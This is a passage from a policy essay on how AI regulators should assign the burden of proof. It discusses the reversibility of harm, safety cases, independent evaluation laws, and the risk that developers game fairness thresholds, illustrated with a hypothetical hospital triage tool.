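Reversibility affects *H*. An employer can withdraw a bad recruitment tool and reconsider the people it rejected. A hospital can switch off a triage tool to prevent further harm, but it cannot bring back a patient who has died. If a developer publishes the weights of a model that can help someone make a biological weapon, the copies cannot be recalled. A regulator could allow a system whose potential harm is minor and reversible, and leave it to critics to show that a better alternative existed, but should count any serious doubt against the developer when the harm is severe and irreversible.

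*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that companies developing the most capable models might have to submit a safety case before a large training run, and that regulators might eventually have to approve the run, as they do for rocket launches. It argues that sharing a risk assessment would add little work, since companies already assess risks when they plan such a run. That is plausible for sharing the document, but waiting for approval could be a much greater burden.

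A bill that Anthropic drafted shows how contentious the burden of proof can be. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), the leaked draft would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that safety advocates thought the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and that Anthropic promised to revise it. A severity threshold alone does not settle how likely the harm must be or who must show it.

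Anthropic's chief executive has since published his own outline for a law. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that developers can never reduce risks "to precisely zero" but can make them very small with the right choices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. Both agree that following safety regulations should not protect a company from liability if it failed to take reasonable care. This would give companies a reason to keep looking for better safeguards after a regulator has approved their systems.

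### Who checks the answers

A regulator cannot rely only on the developer's answers, and proposals for outside checks are becoming more common. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes California's approach. A 2025 law lets developers of the most capable models design their own risk management but requires them to disclose evidence that government bodies can verify. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

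*Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026) reports that the state's Senate passed a provision requiring independent evaluators to test the most capable models for catastrophic risk. The House version of the bill omits the provision, which will lapse unless both chambers pass a final version containing it by 5 January 2027. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that developers of frontier models engage at least one qualified independent evaluator. Federal legislation has largely stalled, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026).

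Independent assessors can still design poor tests. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that outside assessors have fewer conflicts of interest, but that tests that measure what they intend are notoriously difficult to design. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises an OpenAI proposal for being much more specific about overriding state laws than about measurement methods, thresholds and assessors. Without those details, an evaluator could not say how often a model fails or whether a competitor's does better.

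### Objections to stricter duties

Comparing every developer with the best one could entrench large companies. In the hospital example, the better tool had four times as much data on the affected patients, which a small supplier might not be able to get. If the regulator made 15% the legal limit, the small supplier might have to leave the market. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) raises a related concern about who writes the rules, noting that Amodei proposed regulating the AI race while his company was winning it.

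A regulator can reduce this problem by comparing the harm that whole systems cause instead of the error rates of models. When a nurse rechecks doubtful cases, the weaker tool misses 150 urgent patients a year. The better tool on its own would miss about 250 if its missed cases fell in proportion to its errors. A small supplier could therefore meet a demanding standard without matching its rival's data, although its customers would have to pay for the nurse.

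Developers can also game numerical thresholds. Under a common American rule of thumb, a selection process is suspect if one group's selection rate is less than 0.8 times another's. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) points out that this figure comes from legal precedent and tradition, and that no evidence shows it captures unfairness better than 0.7 or 0.9 would. The triage tool would pass easily because it marks 24% of local speakers and 26% of the other patients as urgent, a ratio of 0.92. Yet it misses urgent cases three times as often among the other patients.

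*Fairness Hacking* (2023) describes how a developer can run many fairness tests and report only the ones the system passes, or leave out the groups for which it fails. If a system has an independent 30% chance of passing each of ten tests, it has about a 97% chance of passing at least one. Regulators can make this harder by choosing the tests and groups before anyone sees the results and requiring developers to report every result.

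A demand for proof may also steer effort towards whatever is easiest to prove. A verifier might show that the triage tool never changes its answer when a pulse reading changes by one beat a minute. That proof would be valid, but it wouldn't help the 300 patients the tool missed. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) makes a similar point about outside assessment, which could overlook the most important sources of risk or protect companies more than people. A regulator should therefore find out which failures do the most harm before deciding what kind of evidence to require.

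Delay can also do harm. Suppose that before the hospital had the tool, its nurses missed 400 urgent patients a year in the second group. If the regulator banned the tool for six months while the hospital prepared all three improvements, the nurses would miss about 50 more of these patients than the unimproved tool would have. The regulator would do better to require the nurse's recheck immediately and set deadlines for the interpreter and the extra training data.

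Lawmakers have the same difficulty with frontier models. *Trust but Verify* calls it an evidence dilemma, because acting too early may entrench ineffective policies and waiting may leave people exposed to serious risks. Provisional approval with an early review date is a reasonable compromise when a regulator can withdraw a system before it does much damage. It would not work for a dangerous model whose weights anyone can download.
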